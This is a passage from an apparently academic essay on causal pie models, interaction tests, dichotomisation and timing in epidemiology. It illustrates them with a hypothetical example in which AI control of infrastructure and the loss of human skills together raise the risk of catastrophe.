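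The heart study shows how much this can matter. The two factors were a pair of harmful gene variants and a lack of strenuous exercise. Berzuini and Dawid first treated body mass as deterministic and tested the total effects. They estimated the superadditivity sum, divided by the baseline risk, at 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 1.3, which is too uncertain to establish an interaction. They then treated body mass as chancy and kept it roughly fixed by looking only at people with a body mass index below 25. The estimate rose to 1, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.85, which is strong evidence of an interaction. The two results are compatible because they concern different effects in different groups of patients. Berzuini and Dawid are cautious about the stronger result, since it assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both body mass and heart attacks.

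They conclude that mechanistic interaction "ceases to be meaningful" if deep determinism fails for the outcome itself. They reason that the joint pattern compares several outcomes of the same unit, and that such a comparison makes sense only if real features of the unit fix all those outcomes in advance.

### Why one outcome per world cannot settle the question

Data with one outcome per world cannot distinguish between the two readings of 0.40. A world picked at random has a 40% chance of catastrophe whether 40% of worlds are certain to fail and the rest are certain not to, or every world has a 40% chance. The probability of seeing any given number of catastrophes in a sample of separate worlds is therefore the same in both cases. It is also the same if half of all worlds have a risk of 70% and the other half a risk of 10%.

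The difference would appear if someone could run each world twice from the same starting point:

| Out of 100 worlds with A and B | Catastrophe in both runs | In exactly one run | In neither run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 certain to fail, 60 certain to escape | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Half with a 70% risk, half with a 10% risk | 25 | 30 | 45 |
| Every world with a 40% risk | 16 | 48 | 36 |

Nobody can rerun a world, or a patient's life, to see whether it would turn out differently. Measuring more factors helps only up to a point. If worlds with intense international rivalry turn out to have a 70% risk of catastrophe and calmer worlds a 10% risk, then not all worlds have the same chance. But the 70% could still be a chance that every high-rivalry world shares, or unmeasured factors could make catastrophe certain in 70% of those worlds and impossible in the rest. Researchers could settle this only by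 finding groups with risks of 0% or 100%. Otherwise, a determinist can always say that they haven't measured enough.

Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, show that this uncertainty affects even a perfect randomised trial. They divide the variation in outcomes into differences between units, differences between repeated runs of the same study, inherent chance within one run, and measurement error. A researcher with one trial cannot fully separate these sources and has to assume which are present, and those assumptions affect what counts as the effect of a treatment. Bynum and colleagues find that the effect can be positive under one definition and negative under another, even for the same unit. For instance, AI control might happen to avert a disaster in the history that actually unfolds but make disasters more frequent over many reruns of that history.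 They suggest that researchers report estimates under several plausible definitions.

Many statisticians no longer see fixed potential outcomes as a natural starting point. *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, endorses Spiegelman's remark that real-world outcomes are stochastic. This is a modeling assumption, and the table shows why ordinary data could not confirm it.

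### How likely is it that A was needed?

Suppose a catastrophe has happened in a world with both factors, and investigators ask whether it would have happened without A. They need the probability of necessary causation. *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system* (2025) defines this as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the exposure, for units that had both. Here A is the exposure, and the risk of catastrophe is 0.40 with both factors and 0.15 with B alone.

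The answer depends on how the outcomes with and without A go together in the same world, which no data can show. Three assumptions lead to three answers:

| Out of 100 worlds with B | Catastrophe with or without A | Only with A | Only without A | Never | Probability that A was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism, and A never prevents a catastrophe | 15 | 25 | 0 | 60 | 25/40 = 0.625 |
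| Same risks in every world, independent chance draws | 6 | 34 | 9 | 51 | 34/40 = 0.85 |
| The most extreme case that fits the risks | 0 | 40 | 15 | 45 | 40/40 = 1 |

Under determinism and monotonicity, the share of catastrophes that needed A equals the excess fraction for A, because the only catastrophes that didn't need A are those in the 15 doomed worlds.

The reasoning is different if every world has the same risks and chance works separately in each imagined history. A catastrophe under A and B is then no evidence that the world was especially fragile, so the probability of catastrophe without A would have been 15%. A was therefore needed with probability 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. In 9 of 100 worlds, the catastrophe would happen only without A, but this difference is due to chance, not to any systematic protection from A.

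Without either set of assumptions, the probability can be anywhere from 0.625 to 1. It is at least 0.625 because at most 15 of the 40 catastrophes could have happened without A. It is 1 if A would prevent the catastrophe in all 15 worlds where it would happen with B alone.

Beckers gives an example with a factor that does not raise the risk. Two deterministic models fit the same probabilities, but the factor was certainly needed in one and certainly not needed in the other.

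The gap can be much wider than in the AI example. Beckers discusses a case from Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) in which a person must play Russian roulette with either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun, each holding one bullet. Suppose the person picks the six-chamber gun and dies. If a separate spin decides the outcome for each gun, the seven-chamber gun would have saved the person with probability 6/7. If instead anyone the seven-chamber gun would kill would also die with the six-chamber gun, the probability is only 1/7. Under both assumptions, the chance of death is 1/6 with the six-chamber gun and 1/7 with the seven-chamber gun.

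Beckers defends independent draws as the right rule when chance is real. When a catastrophe happens under A and B, we learn how that process turned out, but nothing about how the process with B alone would have turned out. The probability of a catastrophe under B alone therefore stays at 0.15. Dawid (2000) and Robins and Greenland (2000) had suggested similar independence assumptions. Beckers shows that his proposal agrees on this question with a separate one by Galhotra and Halpern (2024).

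But the rule applies only if the model includes all real causes of the outcome. Beckers says this requirement limits the rule's practical use, and gives computer programs, including AI systems, and manufacturing processes as cases that can meet it. A society that relies on AI to run its power grids does not meet it. Two worlds with A and B would differ in thousands of ways that no model includes, and a catastrophe in one of them would be evidence that it had been fragile all along.

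Such differences between worlds can lower the probability that A was needed, even if chance plays a large part. Suppose half of all worlds are fragile, with a 70% risk under both factors and a 30% risk under B alone, and the other half have risks of 10% and 0. The averages are still 0.40 and 0.15. With independent draws in each world, the probability that A was needed is (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 1) / 0.40, or about 0.74. To blame A for a particular catastrophe, investigators would therefore have to defend a view about how much worlds differ as well as a view about chance.

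### Pies that sometimes fail

When outcomes depend on chance, a world where the catastrophe would happen with both A and B, but not with either one alone, no longer shows that the two factors work together. Suppose that A and B have no effect and that every world has a 10% risk of catastrophe under each setting of the two factors, with independent draws. About 8% of worlds (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) would still have this pattern by luck.

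VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes*, keep the pies but no longer assume that a complete pie always produces the outcome. They use a stochastic potential outcome, which is a probability instead of a fixed yes or no, so outcomes vary by chance for each individual as well as between individuals. As Beckers explains their construction, each pie comes with a random variable that determines whether it is sufficient for a given individual on a given occasion. A complete pie might, for example, bring about a catastrophe only half the time.

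Their main result is that the test conditions from the deterministic model remain valid. If the data meet the excess-risk condition, A and B must share a stochastic pie too. It is easy to see why in the simple case:

1. Suppose that no pie contains both A and B. Any pie that is complete when both are present would then also be complete with A alone or with B alone.
2. If each complete pie has the same chance of working in all three settings, a world's risk with both factors can't be higher than its risk with A alone plus its risk with B alone.
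3. Averaging over all worlds gives the same inequality as in the deterministic case. The example violates it, so some pie must contain both factors.

The excess of 0.15 is now a lower bound on the average chance, across worlds, that a pie with both A and B works. It no longer counts worlds that are certain to fail with both factors and certain to escape with only one.

Berzuini and Dawid doubt that this approach covers chance intermediate events that the causes influence. In 2013 they wrote that it still failed to address such cases, though they planned to look for a similar extension of their own method. In *Stochastic Mechanistic Interaction* (2018), they say more mildly that it is unclear whether the approach can handle them. VanderWeele and Robins assume that A and B do not affect the random circumstances. But if A and B change the odds of a war, some of the randomness arises only after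 A and B and depends on them.

The inequality still holds, because one can average over war and peace to give each world an overall chance of catastrophe under each setting, and the average risks are still 0.40, 0.10 and 0.15. But the resulting pie's random slice, which A and B leave untouched, may be only a mathematical device, much like the list of potential outcomes in formal determinism. This is a minor worry for genes that act through a short chain of chemical steps, but in an AI catastrophe that takes years, almost every route from A and B to the outcome would pass through chance events that A and B influence.

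Berzuini and Dawid also ask whether the outcome in observational data is the same as the one that would have occurred if someone had set the same factors deliberately. If the chance draw could differ between the two cases, it is not clear how the draws relate. They think this matters when using observations to predict the results of an intervention.

### Interaction as a departure from noisy-OR

In 2018, Berzuini and Dawid dropped the requirement that real conditions fix the outcome and defined interaction directly in terms of probabilities. They argue that a deterministic description may be too detailed to be useful even where one exists. For example, it is sensible for most purposes to treat the sex of an embryo as a coin toss, although a full description of the sperm and egg might allow an exact prediction.

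They start with the case of no interaction, using the example of two bowlers who each try to knock down their own pin. The outcome occurs if at least one pin falls. A bigger ball makes a bowler more likely to succeed. If neither bowler's performance depends on the size of the other's ball, the probability that both pins stay up is the product of the two probabilities of failure. This is the noisy-OR model, in which each cause independently has some chance of producing the outcome. A "leaky" version adds a background chance that the outcome occurs without either cause.

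In the AI example, the chance of escaping a catastrophe is 0.98 with neither factor, 0.90 with A alone and 0.85 with B alone. Adding A multiplies the chance of escape by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. If A and B don't interact, A has the same proportional effect when B is present, so the chance of escape with both is 0.85 × 0.90/0.98, or about 0.78. The predicted joint risk is therefore

1 − (0.90 × 0.85 / 0.98) ≈ 0.22.

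The actual joint risk is 0.40. With B present, A multiplies the chance of escape by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71, a proportionally larger reduction than A causes without B. Berzuini and Dawid call this mechanistic interaction. If the outcome is deterministic, their definition requires some set of circumstances in which the outcome occurs only when both factors are present, so it includes the deterministic idea as a special case.

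Berzuini and Dawid's new definition can also handle intermediate events that involve chance. Their example is an experiment by Brader and colleagues, in which white adults read a newspaper story about the costs of immigration. The story described the immigrants as either Latino or white, and readers were more likely to oppose immigration when it described them as Latino. The story may have had this effect partly by making readers anxious, and it need not fully determine how anxious they become. Berzuini and Dawid show that, under their assumptions, researchers could still use the superadditivity condition to test whether the story and the reader's age interact in their total effects. Berzuini and Dawid's 2013 approach did not allow this test.

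Roland Ramsahai proposed another purely probabilistic definition in 2013. As Berzuini and Dawid describe it, two yes-or-no factors interact if the outcome is more likely with both than with either one alone. Berzuini and Dawid acknowledge that his approach is more general in some ways, since it doesn't assume that the factors raise the risk, but they consider the definition too weak. If having no ball counts as the absence of a factor, two bowlers who throw independently are more likely to knock down a pin than one bowler alone. Ramsahai's definition would count this as an interaction, although neither bowler affects the other.

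The same four risks can be compared with each of these standards:

| Condition | The joint risk must exceed |
|---|---|
| Riskier with both factors than with either alone (Ramsahai) | 0.15 |
| Riskier than noisy-OR predicts (Berzuini and Dawid) | 0.22 |
| Superadditivity | 0.23 |
| Excess-risk condition | 0.25 |

A joint risk of 0.40 meets all four conditions. At 0.20, the factors would interact under Ramsahai's definition only.

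Berzuini and Dawid test for interaction with superadditivity, a slightly stricter condition than their own definition, because worlds differ in ways nobody has measured. Suppose that in half of all worlds only A matters and raises the risk from 0 to 0.20, and that in the other half only B matters and raises it from 0 to 0.30. The average risks are 0.10 with A alone, 0.15 with B alone and 0.25 with both. Noisy-OR would predict about 0.235 from these averages, so A and B seem to interact, yet they don't interact in either kind of world. The joint risk equals, rather than exceeds, the sum of the separate risks, so the superadditivity condition correctly fails.

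This also means that whether two causes interact, in Berzuini and Dawid's sense, depends on how the situation is described. Here, A and B interact only if one ignores the difference between the two kinds of world. Berzuini and Dawid accept this and always define interaction relative to chosen background circumstances.

Both tests require an assumption about whether each factor raises or lowers the risk. The superadditivity test requires that neither factor lower the chance of the outcome in any of the circumstances under consideration. An AI controller can still avert some disasters, as long as it does not make a catastrophe less likely overall in any set of circumstances. The stricter excess-risk condition allows a factor to lower the risk, but only if it does so in all circumstances. Neither test would apply if AI control made well-governed countries safer and badly governed ones more dangerous,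 unless researchers could measure how well countries are governed and test each group separately.

If the assumption about direction holds and there is no confounding, a mix of different kinds of worlds, none with interaction, could produce a joint risk of at most 0.23. The joint risk is 0.40, so under these assumptions losing the ability to run the infrastructure by hand must make AI control more dangerous in at least some circumstances, even if chance decides which worlds collapse.

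## Yes-or-no factors and versions that allow degrees

AI control and the loss of human skills both come in degrees, but that conclusion still treats each as either present or absent. One country might let AI systems balance the load on a few power lines while another lets them run the whole grid. To draw a pie or run a test, researchers have to pick a threshold on each scale above which the factor counts as present. Their choice can change which pies there are, and can make two causes that act separately look as if they work together.

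### Why a slice is either in place or missing

A complete pie guarantees its outcome, and a pie can be complete only if each component is a condition that either holds or doesn't. The outcome must likewise be a definite event, because no set of conditions can guarantee that "the power supply gets worse" until someone specifies how much worse.

One can keep a scale by splitting it into several yes-or-no conditions, such as "the crews need more than a day to restart the grid by hand" and "the crews need more than a week". The number of possible pies then grows quickly. Lee counts (L1 + 1) × (L2 + 1) kinds of pie for two factors with L1 and L2 levels, which gives nine kinds for two yes-or-no factors, 16 for two factors with three levels each and 121 for two with ten each. Data on two factors with ten levels each supply only 100 risks, too few to determine how common each of the 121 kinds is.

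Most researchers therefore settle for one threshold per factor, which loses information. *Individual participant data meta‐analysis to examine interactions*, a set of recommendations for medical statisticians, points out that people just below a threshold are rarely completely different from people just above it. It cites an analysis of exercise programmes in pregnancy, in which splitting women into two groups by body mass index lost as much information as discarding about a third of the data.

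Lee, Hubbard and Schuler (2026) take a more favourable view in *Bridging binarization*, showing that the effect of a factor cut in two is meaningful. It compares a policy that moves every unit above the threshold with one that moves every unit below it, while the relative odds of the values on each side stay as they were. Suppose B means that crews need more than a week to restart the grid. The effect of B then depends on how many of the countries above the threshold need two weeks and how many need six months. If more of them come to need six months, the effect changes even though the mechanism is the same.

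The harm also depends on whether the factor really works in steps. *Interpreting Mendelian-randomization estimates of the effects of categorical exposures* contrasts obesity with cleft lip and palate. Obesity probably raises the risk of diabetes only through body mass, and nothing special happens at the official threshold, a body mass index of 30. But a child either has a cleft, and will probably have surgery for it, or doesn't. Reliance on AI may have a few real steps, such as the day a utility removes its manual controls, but the loss of human skill seems more gradual, like a rise in body mass.

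### What happens to the pies when the threshold moves

*Deep determinism and the assessment of mechanistic interaction between categorical and continuous variables* (Berzuini and Dawid, 2010) gives a simple case of a factor with three levels. At level 2 the factor causes the outcome on its own, at level 1 it does so only together with a second factor, and at level 0 the outcome never occurs.

AI control of infrastructure could have three levels. At level 0 people run the infrastructure, at level 1 AI systems run it but people can override them, and at level 2 nobody can override them. If the AI controller is going to fail, human skills matter only at level 1. At level 2, skilled people have no override to use.

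| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have kept their skills | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| People have lost their skills | No catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

Suppose that the three levels are equally common, whether or not people have kept their skills. If A means "AI systems run the infrastructure", it covers levels 1 and 2. The risk is then 0.5 with A alone, 0 with B alone and 1 with both, so R11 − R10 − R01 is 0.5 and the test detects a shared pie. If A means "nobody can override the AI systems", it covers only level 2. The risk is then 1 with A alone, 0.5 with B alone and 1 with both, so R11 − R10 − R01 is −0.5 and the test doesn't detect a shared pie.

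Under the second definition, the catastrophes at level 1 happen in worlds with B but without A, so they move to a pie with B alone. The fact that AI systems were running everything is then hidden in that pie's background slice. This breaks the rule that background factors must be the same whatever value A takes, because raising AI control to level 2 would remove this factor.

Under the first definition, "with A" doesn't determine a single outcome. When skills are intact, a world with A avoids catastrophe at level 1 but suffers one at level 2.

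### Conditions for ordered and continuous factors

*Sufficient cause interactions for categorical and ordinal exposures with three levels* (VanderWeele, 2010) distinguishes weak from strong interactions. In a weak interaction, a mechanism operates at certain values of the two factors but not when either factor takes some particular other value. In a strong interaction, it does not operate when either factor takes any other value. The two definitions coincide for yes-or-no factors, because each factor has only one other value.

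In the table above, AI control at level 1 and lost skills have a weak interaction. The catastrophe doesn't happen if AI control drops to level 0 or if people keep their skills, but it still happens if AI control rises to level 2, so the interaction isn't strong.

VanderWeele derives conditions on the data for both kinds and relates them to the coefficients of regression models. In the basic test, R22 is the risk with both factors at level 2, R21 is the risk with the first at level 2 and the second at level 1, and so on. If no unit has a strong interaction at level 2, every unit that has the outcome there also has it after at least one of the four possible ways of lowering a single factor. R22 then cannot exceed R21 + R20 + R12 + R02, so if it does, at least one unit must have a strong interaction. This condition is hard to meet. But if neither factor ever prevents the outcome, a unit that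 avoids the outcome when one factor is lowered to level 1 also avoids it when that factor is lowered to level 0, so R22 > R21 + R12 is enough.

Continuous factors have no natural levels, so researchers have looked for conditions under which the test stays valid when they cut the scale in two. *Inference for Causal Interactions for Continuous Exposures under Dichotomization* (VanderWeele, Chen and Ahsan, 2011) focuses on the case where one factor is continuous and the other is truly yes-or-no. Berzuini and Dawid (2013) let both factors have many levels and describe their results as substantially in agreement with that paper's.

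Berzuini and Dawid's version, which assumes determinism, restricts where researchers can set the thresholds. Suppose researchers want to show that keeping human skills would protect some world however much control AI systems had. Evidence that skills protect it at level 1 of AI control is not enough, because they might not protect it at level 2. Researchers must therefore set the threshold for one factor, here AI control, at its highest level, but they can set the other threshold anywhere. They must also assume that AI control either never prevents the outcome or never causes it, and that the comparison is free of confounding.

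The last condition is that the two factors be independent among units with the same values of the measured background variables. This condition can be dropped if "present" stands for a single value of the second factor. It was unnecessary in the study of early heart attacks because "inactive" meant exactly zero days of strenuous exercise a week.

Berzuini and Dawid's 2018 version, in which the outcome can depend on chance, drops the restriction to the highest level. They prove that if neither factor ever lowers the risk, a joint risk above the superadditivity threshold implies an interaction for any choice of cut-offs. This interaction means only that, at some pair of levels, raising one factor strengthens the effect of the other. Unless both factors are truly yes-or-no, the proof still requires independence, which ensures that units with a high level of A have the same mix of levels whether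 B is high or low.

### How separate causes can pass the test

This example shows what can go wrong without independence. Suppose two factors each have levels 0, 1 and 2, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.95 raised to the sum of their levels. This is a noisy-OR model, so the causes act separately.

Suppose that worlds with only one factor have it at level 1, while worlds with both have each at level 2. Researchers who record only whether a factor is present at all would see these risks:

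- with neither factor, 0;
- with A alone, 1 − 0.95 = 0.05;
- with B alone, 0.05;
- with both, 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185.

The excess is 0.185 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.085, so the test indicates an interaction. Testing for superadditivity gives the same result because the risk with neither factor is zero. The conclusion that the factors interact is mistaken, and a larger sample would make researchers more confident in it.

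The error disappears if the risks being compared use the same factor levels. With one factor at level 2 and the other at 0, the risk is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. Two such risks add up to 0.195, more than the 0.185 risk with both factors at level 2, so the test correctly fails. It also fails if the levels are independent. If half of the worlds with a factor have it at level 1 and half at level 2, regardless of the other factor, the risk is about 0.074 for each factor alone and 0.142 for both, less than the sum of the separate risks.

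The link between the factors doesn't have to be perfect to produce an excess. Suppose a quarter of the worlds with only one factor have it at level 2, and in worlds with both, each factor independently has a three-quarters chance of being at level 2. The excess is still about 0.04.

A stricter threshold doesn't help in the original example either. If only level 2 counts as present, every world has both factors or neither, so there are no worlds with only one factor for comparison.

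Thoresen (2019), in *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization*, found the same problem in ordinary regression. He proved that when two correlated factors with bell-shaped distributions and no interaction are cut at the same point, a false interaction appears unless the cut is exactly at the median or, in a special case, the factors' effects cancel. The direction of the false interaction depends on the distribution. In simulations with a correlation of 0.5 and cuts at the 60th percentile, the false term was −0.16 for bell-shaped distributions and +1.38 for a skewed one in which a few units have very high values. A false term can therefore also hide a real interaction of the opposite sign.

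He uses health records of 132,150 Norwegians, 2,542 of whom later died of a heart attack, to show how large the effect can be. When he kept body mass and blood pressure as continuous measurements, the interaction between them was too small to matter in practice. When he instead classed people as obese or not obese and their blood pressure as high or normal, obesity seemed to multiply the odds of death by 2.25 among people with normal blood pressure but by only 1.49 among those with high blood pressure.

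### Why AI factors invite this error

AI factors that come in degrees are likely to rise together. As AI systems take over more of the grid, operators get less practice, and as operators lose their skills, companies have more reason to hand over the rest. Pressure to cut costs increases both automation and skill loss. A country with only one of the two factors is probably at an early stage and has a little of it, while a country with both probably has a lot of each, which is the pattern that produced the false finding.

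Berzuini and Dawid (2010) tested smoking together with a genetic variant. They divided smoking into two categories based on a rough daily count of cigarettes. They could argue that the two factors were independent because nothing was known to suggest that the gene affects whether people smoke. That argument doesn't work for AI control and the skills of human operators, because there is reason to think one affects the other.

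Measuring common causes would solve only part of the problem. Researchers could compare countries under similar commercial pressure, but AI control would still erode skills directly within each group, so the levels of AI control and skill loss would still rise together.

The running example is exposed to this error too. Its risks are 0.02 with neither factor, 0.10 with A alone, 0.15 with B alone and 0.40 with both. Suppose that worlds with both factors have twice as much of each as worlds with only one, and that every additional unit of a factor multiplies the chance of escape by the same amount, as before. With no interaction at all, the chance of escape would be

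0.98 × (0.90/0.98)² × (0.85/0.98)² ≈ 0.62.

The joint risk would be about 0.38, nearly all of the 0.40. It would reach 0.40 if worlds with both factors had about 2.2 times as much of each as worlds with only that factor. The earlier conclusion that A and B share a pie therefore holds only if "AI systems run critical infrastructure" and "people can no longer run it without AI" mean the same thing in worlds with one factor as in worlds with both.

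Researchers can check this by recording levels and trying several cut-offs. *A Simulation Study of Categorizing Continuous Exposure Variables Measured with Error*, which concerns autism research, recommends reporting results for a wide range of cut-offs, because different cut-offs can give vastly different estimates and reporting only one makes it easy to fish for a desired result. For AI, the decisive comparison would need countries that depend completely on AI systems but have kept all their human skills. If dependence on AI and loss of human skills increase together, there may be no such countries.

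### Degrees of catastrophe

Loss of human control can also come in degrees. An AI system might shut people out of the power grid for a week, or permanently out of the grid, the banks and the army. Zaidi and VanderWeele (2021), in *Sufficient Cause Interactions for Categorical and Ordinal Outcomes*, extend the pie model to such cases. They draw a separate set of pies for each level of the outcome, or for each group of levels that a researcher wants to treat as one event.

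The pies can differ from one level of the outcome to the next. Zaidi and VanderWeele imagine a patient with HIV in whom one viral mutation is enough for partial resistance to a drug, while full resistance takes two. Similarly, in some world AI control alone might lead to a temporary loss of control, and AI control together with lost skills to a permanent one. If "catastrophe" includes the temporary loss, the pie contains only AI control, and keeping skilled crews would not prevent the catastrophe. If it means only the permanent loss, the pie also contains lost skills, and keeping the crews would prevent it.

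If losing human skills turns a temporary loss of control, the middle level of the outcome, into a permanent one, it counts as preventing the temporary loss. A factor that only ever makes things worse can therefore remove cases from the middle level, so the usual monotonicity argument fails. The older theory of yes-or-no outcomes could not supply tests for this situation. Zaidi and VanderWeele derive new ones that also use the risks of the worst level.

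They apply their tests to 484 samples of HIV, asking whether two mutations work together to produce resistance to the drug etravirine. Of the 12 samples with both mutations, 7 were partly resistant and 4 fully resistant. Without assuming monotonicity, there was evidence of a shared pie for resistance of any degree (p = 0.020), but not for partial resistance alone (p = 0.112) or full resistance alone (p = 0.168). The estimated excess was positive for all three outcomes, so the difference may only reflect the small number of samples, and it does not show that the mutations cooperate in causing some resistance but not full resistance.

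With larger samples, the cut-off could still matter. The risks in the running example might break down as follows:

| Outcome | Neither factor | A alone | B alone | Both | R11 − R10 − R01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable catastrophe | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Permanent catastrophe | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Either | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The overall excess of 0.15 is the sum of the other two excesses, and all of it comes from recoverable catastrophes. For permanent catastrophes, the data don't establish that A and B share a pie. Someone who cares mainly about permanent catastrophes would therefore learn little from a test that used the broader definition.

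### When a threshold is legitimate

One defence of treating an outcome as yes-or-no is that some outcomes are irreversible, with human extinction the clearest case. The usual objection to a cut-off is that cases just below and just above it are nearly the same, such as patients with blood pressures of 119 and 121. Two societies may also look alike on the day their power grids fail, but if one rebuilds and the other never does, the difference between them keeps growing, so the line between them is not arbitrary.

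*Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* allows for cut points set independently of the data, such as the test scores the US armed forces use to decide whom to enlist. It suggests that researchers who suspect real underlying groups should look for them with statistical methods instead of imposing a line. The point of no return is a better candidate than most thresholds for marking a real group, because it would be the same for every researcher, regardless of their data.

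The defence works well for extinction but less well for loss of control, which can be permanent and still partial. People might never regain control of the power grid yet keep control of their governments, and how much they would have to lose before it counted as a catastrophe is again a matter of degree. It may also be uncertain at the time whether a loss is irreversible. A society with a 30% chance of recovering within a century is not clearly on either side of the line, and observers would have to wait to classify it.

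Defining the outcome sharply doesn't settle where to divide the factors. In the false finding above, the catastrophe either happened or didn't, and the error came entirely from splitting the causes into yes and no. Someone who defines catastrophe as human extinction still has to say how much reliance on AI counts as reliance, and check that this amount is the same in worlds where people have kept their skills as in worlds where they have lost them.

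## The timing and order of causes

Even when A, B and catastrophe are sharply defined, a causal pie does not show when its components occurred or in what order, how long the outcome took to follow, or when anyone noticed it. For a catastrophe that develops over a decade, these details could matter as much as the list of causes.

### Induction and latent periods

Rothman had described some of this in words in a 1981 paper that distinguished two intervals. The induction period of a component runs from when it acts to when the disease starts, and the latent period runs from then until someone detects the disease.

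Suppose that AI systems take over the grid in year 1 (A), the last skilled crews retire in year 6 (B), and an attack on the control software in year 8 completes the pie. The induction period is seven years for A, two years for B and zero for the attack. Each component, not the catastrophe as a whole, has an induction period, and the last component's is always zero. If the damage stays hidden until year 10, the latent period is two years. The pie diagram doesn't show these intervals, so it would look the same if all three events had happened in one afternoon.

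Poole (2010), in *How many are affected?*, says that researchers estimating a factor's effect on risk over some period should count the factor only if it is in place when the period starts. Suppose someone instead sorted worlds by whether they had A and B at any time in the ten years. A world with A that collapsed in year 3 could not lose its human skills in year 6, so it would land in the group with A alone. The group with both factors would contain only worlds that had lasted long enough to acquire both. This would lower R11 and raise R10, and the excess-risk test could miss a shared pie.

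### What happens when a pie is complete

Epidemiologists have used two versions of the model, which differ on what happens when the pie is complete. In one, the outcome occurs at that instant, though nobody may recognise it yet. Rothman and Greenland take this view and equate completion with the onset of the earliest stage of the disease. In the other, completion only starts a process that leads to the disease later. Rothman's 1976 definition of a cause, quoted in *Educational note*, fits this version because it describes a cause as something that "initiates or permits" a sequence of events ending in the effect.

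Whether a world counts as a case can depend on which event we define as the catastrophe. Suppose that in year 8 AI systems control so much of the economy that nobody can switch them off, and that society collapses in year 13 as a result. The catastrophe falls within the ten-year time horizon if we define it as the loss of control, but not if we define it as the collapse.

A complete pie must guarantee the result, even if it only starts the process that leads to it. If governments could have stopped the collapse in year 10 by restoring manual control, their failure to do so was another component, so the pie was not yet complete in year 8. The pie is complete only at the point of no return. In an accumulative catastrophe, that point may come years before the collapse, or only shortly before it if people have many chances to recover.

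### Causes that only change the date

Gatto and Campbell use an invented study of liver cancer to show how timing affects measures of risk. In their model, either of two pies can cause liver cancer. One contains a deletion of the GSTm1 gene, exposure to aflatoxin (a poison from mould on food) and some background factors. The other contains hepatitis C, alcohol and other background factors. A researcher follows 100 people with the deletion and 100 who are identical except that they lack it. After 12 years, 5 people with the deletion and 3 without it have liver cancer.

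One of the five, whom they label GD3, catches hepatitis C at the end of year 2 and completes the aflatoxin pie at the end of year 4. By the end of year 8 she has also drunk enough alcohol to complete the other pie. Without the deletion she would still have developed cancer, but in year 8 instead of year 4. As Poole points out, the deletion doesn't change her 12-year risk, because she would have cancer by then with or without it. It doesn't change her 2-year risk either, because she wouldn't have cancer yet. It does raise her 6-year risk. Whether the deletion affects her risk therefore depends on the period over which the researcher measures it.

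Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, distinguish excess cases, which count towards the excess fraction, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure was necessary for the disease to occur when it did. Every excess case is also an etiologic case, but GD3 is etiologic but not excess. Of the five cases with the deletion, two are excess cases, GD3 is a third etiologic case, and the other two people developed cancer through the hepatitis pie. The excess fraction is therefore 40%, but the deletion helped to cause 60% of the cases. This difference matters in lawsuits, where people have read such fractions as the likelihood that an exposure caused a particular person's illness.

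Even this perfect study could not show the 60%. The people with the deletion had 1,167 person-years free of liver cancer, and their counterparts had 1,187. Poole notes that the 20-year difference could mean that five people lost four years each, that four people lost five, or that three people lost an average of 6.7. He takes five to be the true number, but by Gatto and Campbell's own classification the deletion affected only three people.

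In the AI example, the excess fraction of 62.5% for A leaves out the 15 of 40 catastrophes that would have happened within ten years anyway, but A may have brought some or all of those forward. If A never prevents or delays a catastrophe, it contributed to somewhere between 62.5% and 100% of them. Over a long enough period, the excess fraction for A is zero if every world will eventually complete some pie with or without A, even if A brings every catastrophe forward by a century.

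A factor can also both cause an outcome and delay it. Suzuki reports that, for a single yes-or-no factor, units fall into 24 sequence types, one for each possible order of four events: the completion of each of the three kinds of pie and the end of the study. In two of these types, the factor is the actual cause of the outcome, but the outcome would have come sooner without it. For example, AI systems might take over from human operators who would have blundered into a catastrophe in year 4, avoid that blunder, and cause a different catastrophe in year 7. AI control would then have caused the catastrophe that happened, but also delayed catastrophe by three years.

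### Two complete pies and one catastrophe

Poole also finds a contradiction in GD3's history:

1. A complete pie guarantees the outcome.
2. GD3 completes one pie in year 4 and another in year 8.
3. She must therefore develop liver cancer twice.
4. Gatto and Campbell assume that liver cancer can happen to a person only once.

He accepts recurrent outcomes such as diarrhoea or heart attacks, where someone who completes two pies can fall ill twice. But he writes that a complete pie without an outcome "cannot be". He finds the same problem in a 2008 textbook example by Rothman and colleagues, in which some people complete three pies but fall ill once.

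Human extinction and a permanent loss of human control can each happen only once. Suppose, as in one of the earlier ways of splitting the example, that the same world has the background factors for both the A pie and the B pie. The A pie leads to extinction in year 3, and a solar storm completes the B pie in year 8. By definition, the completed B pie guarantees an extinction, but that extinction can no longer happen. A blackout from which society recovers doesn't raise this problem, because there can be another in year 8. Poole's objection therefore applies to permanent catastrophes, which are what people usually mean by "existential".

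Poole's solution is that nobody can complete both pies. He argues that if an outcome cannot recur, the background factors of each pie must include the opposite of some component of every other pie. But this doesn't work well for GD3. In the example, she would have developed cancer in year 8 without the deletion, which could not happen if a fixed trait prevented her from completing the hepatitis pie. The missing component has to be something that the first cancer removes, such as never having had liver cancer.

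For AI, this means adding the slice "no permanent catastrophe has happened yet" to every pie for a permanent catastrophe. The first catastrophe removes this slice from all the other pies, so they are never complete. Philosophers call this pattern pre-emption. In an essay reprinted with his *Postscripts to "Causation"*, David Lewis discusses cases where one cause interferes with a backup that would otherwise have produced the same effect.

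The new slice is not a background factor, because A can remove it by causing an earlier catastrophe. The excess-risk test still works, though. Its proof requires that, in a world with the joint pattern, a pie without B would also be complete with A alone. That remains true because no catastrophe happens in such a world with A alone, so the new slice stays in place.

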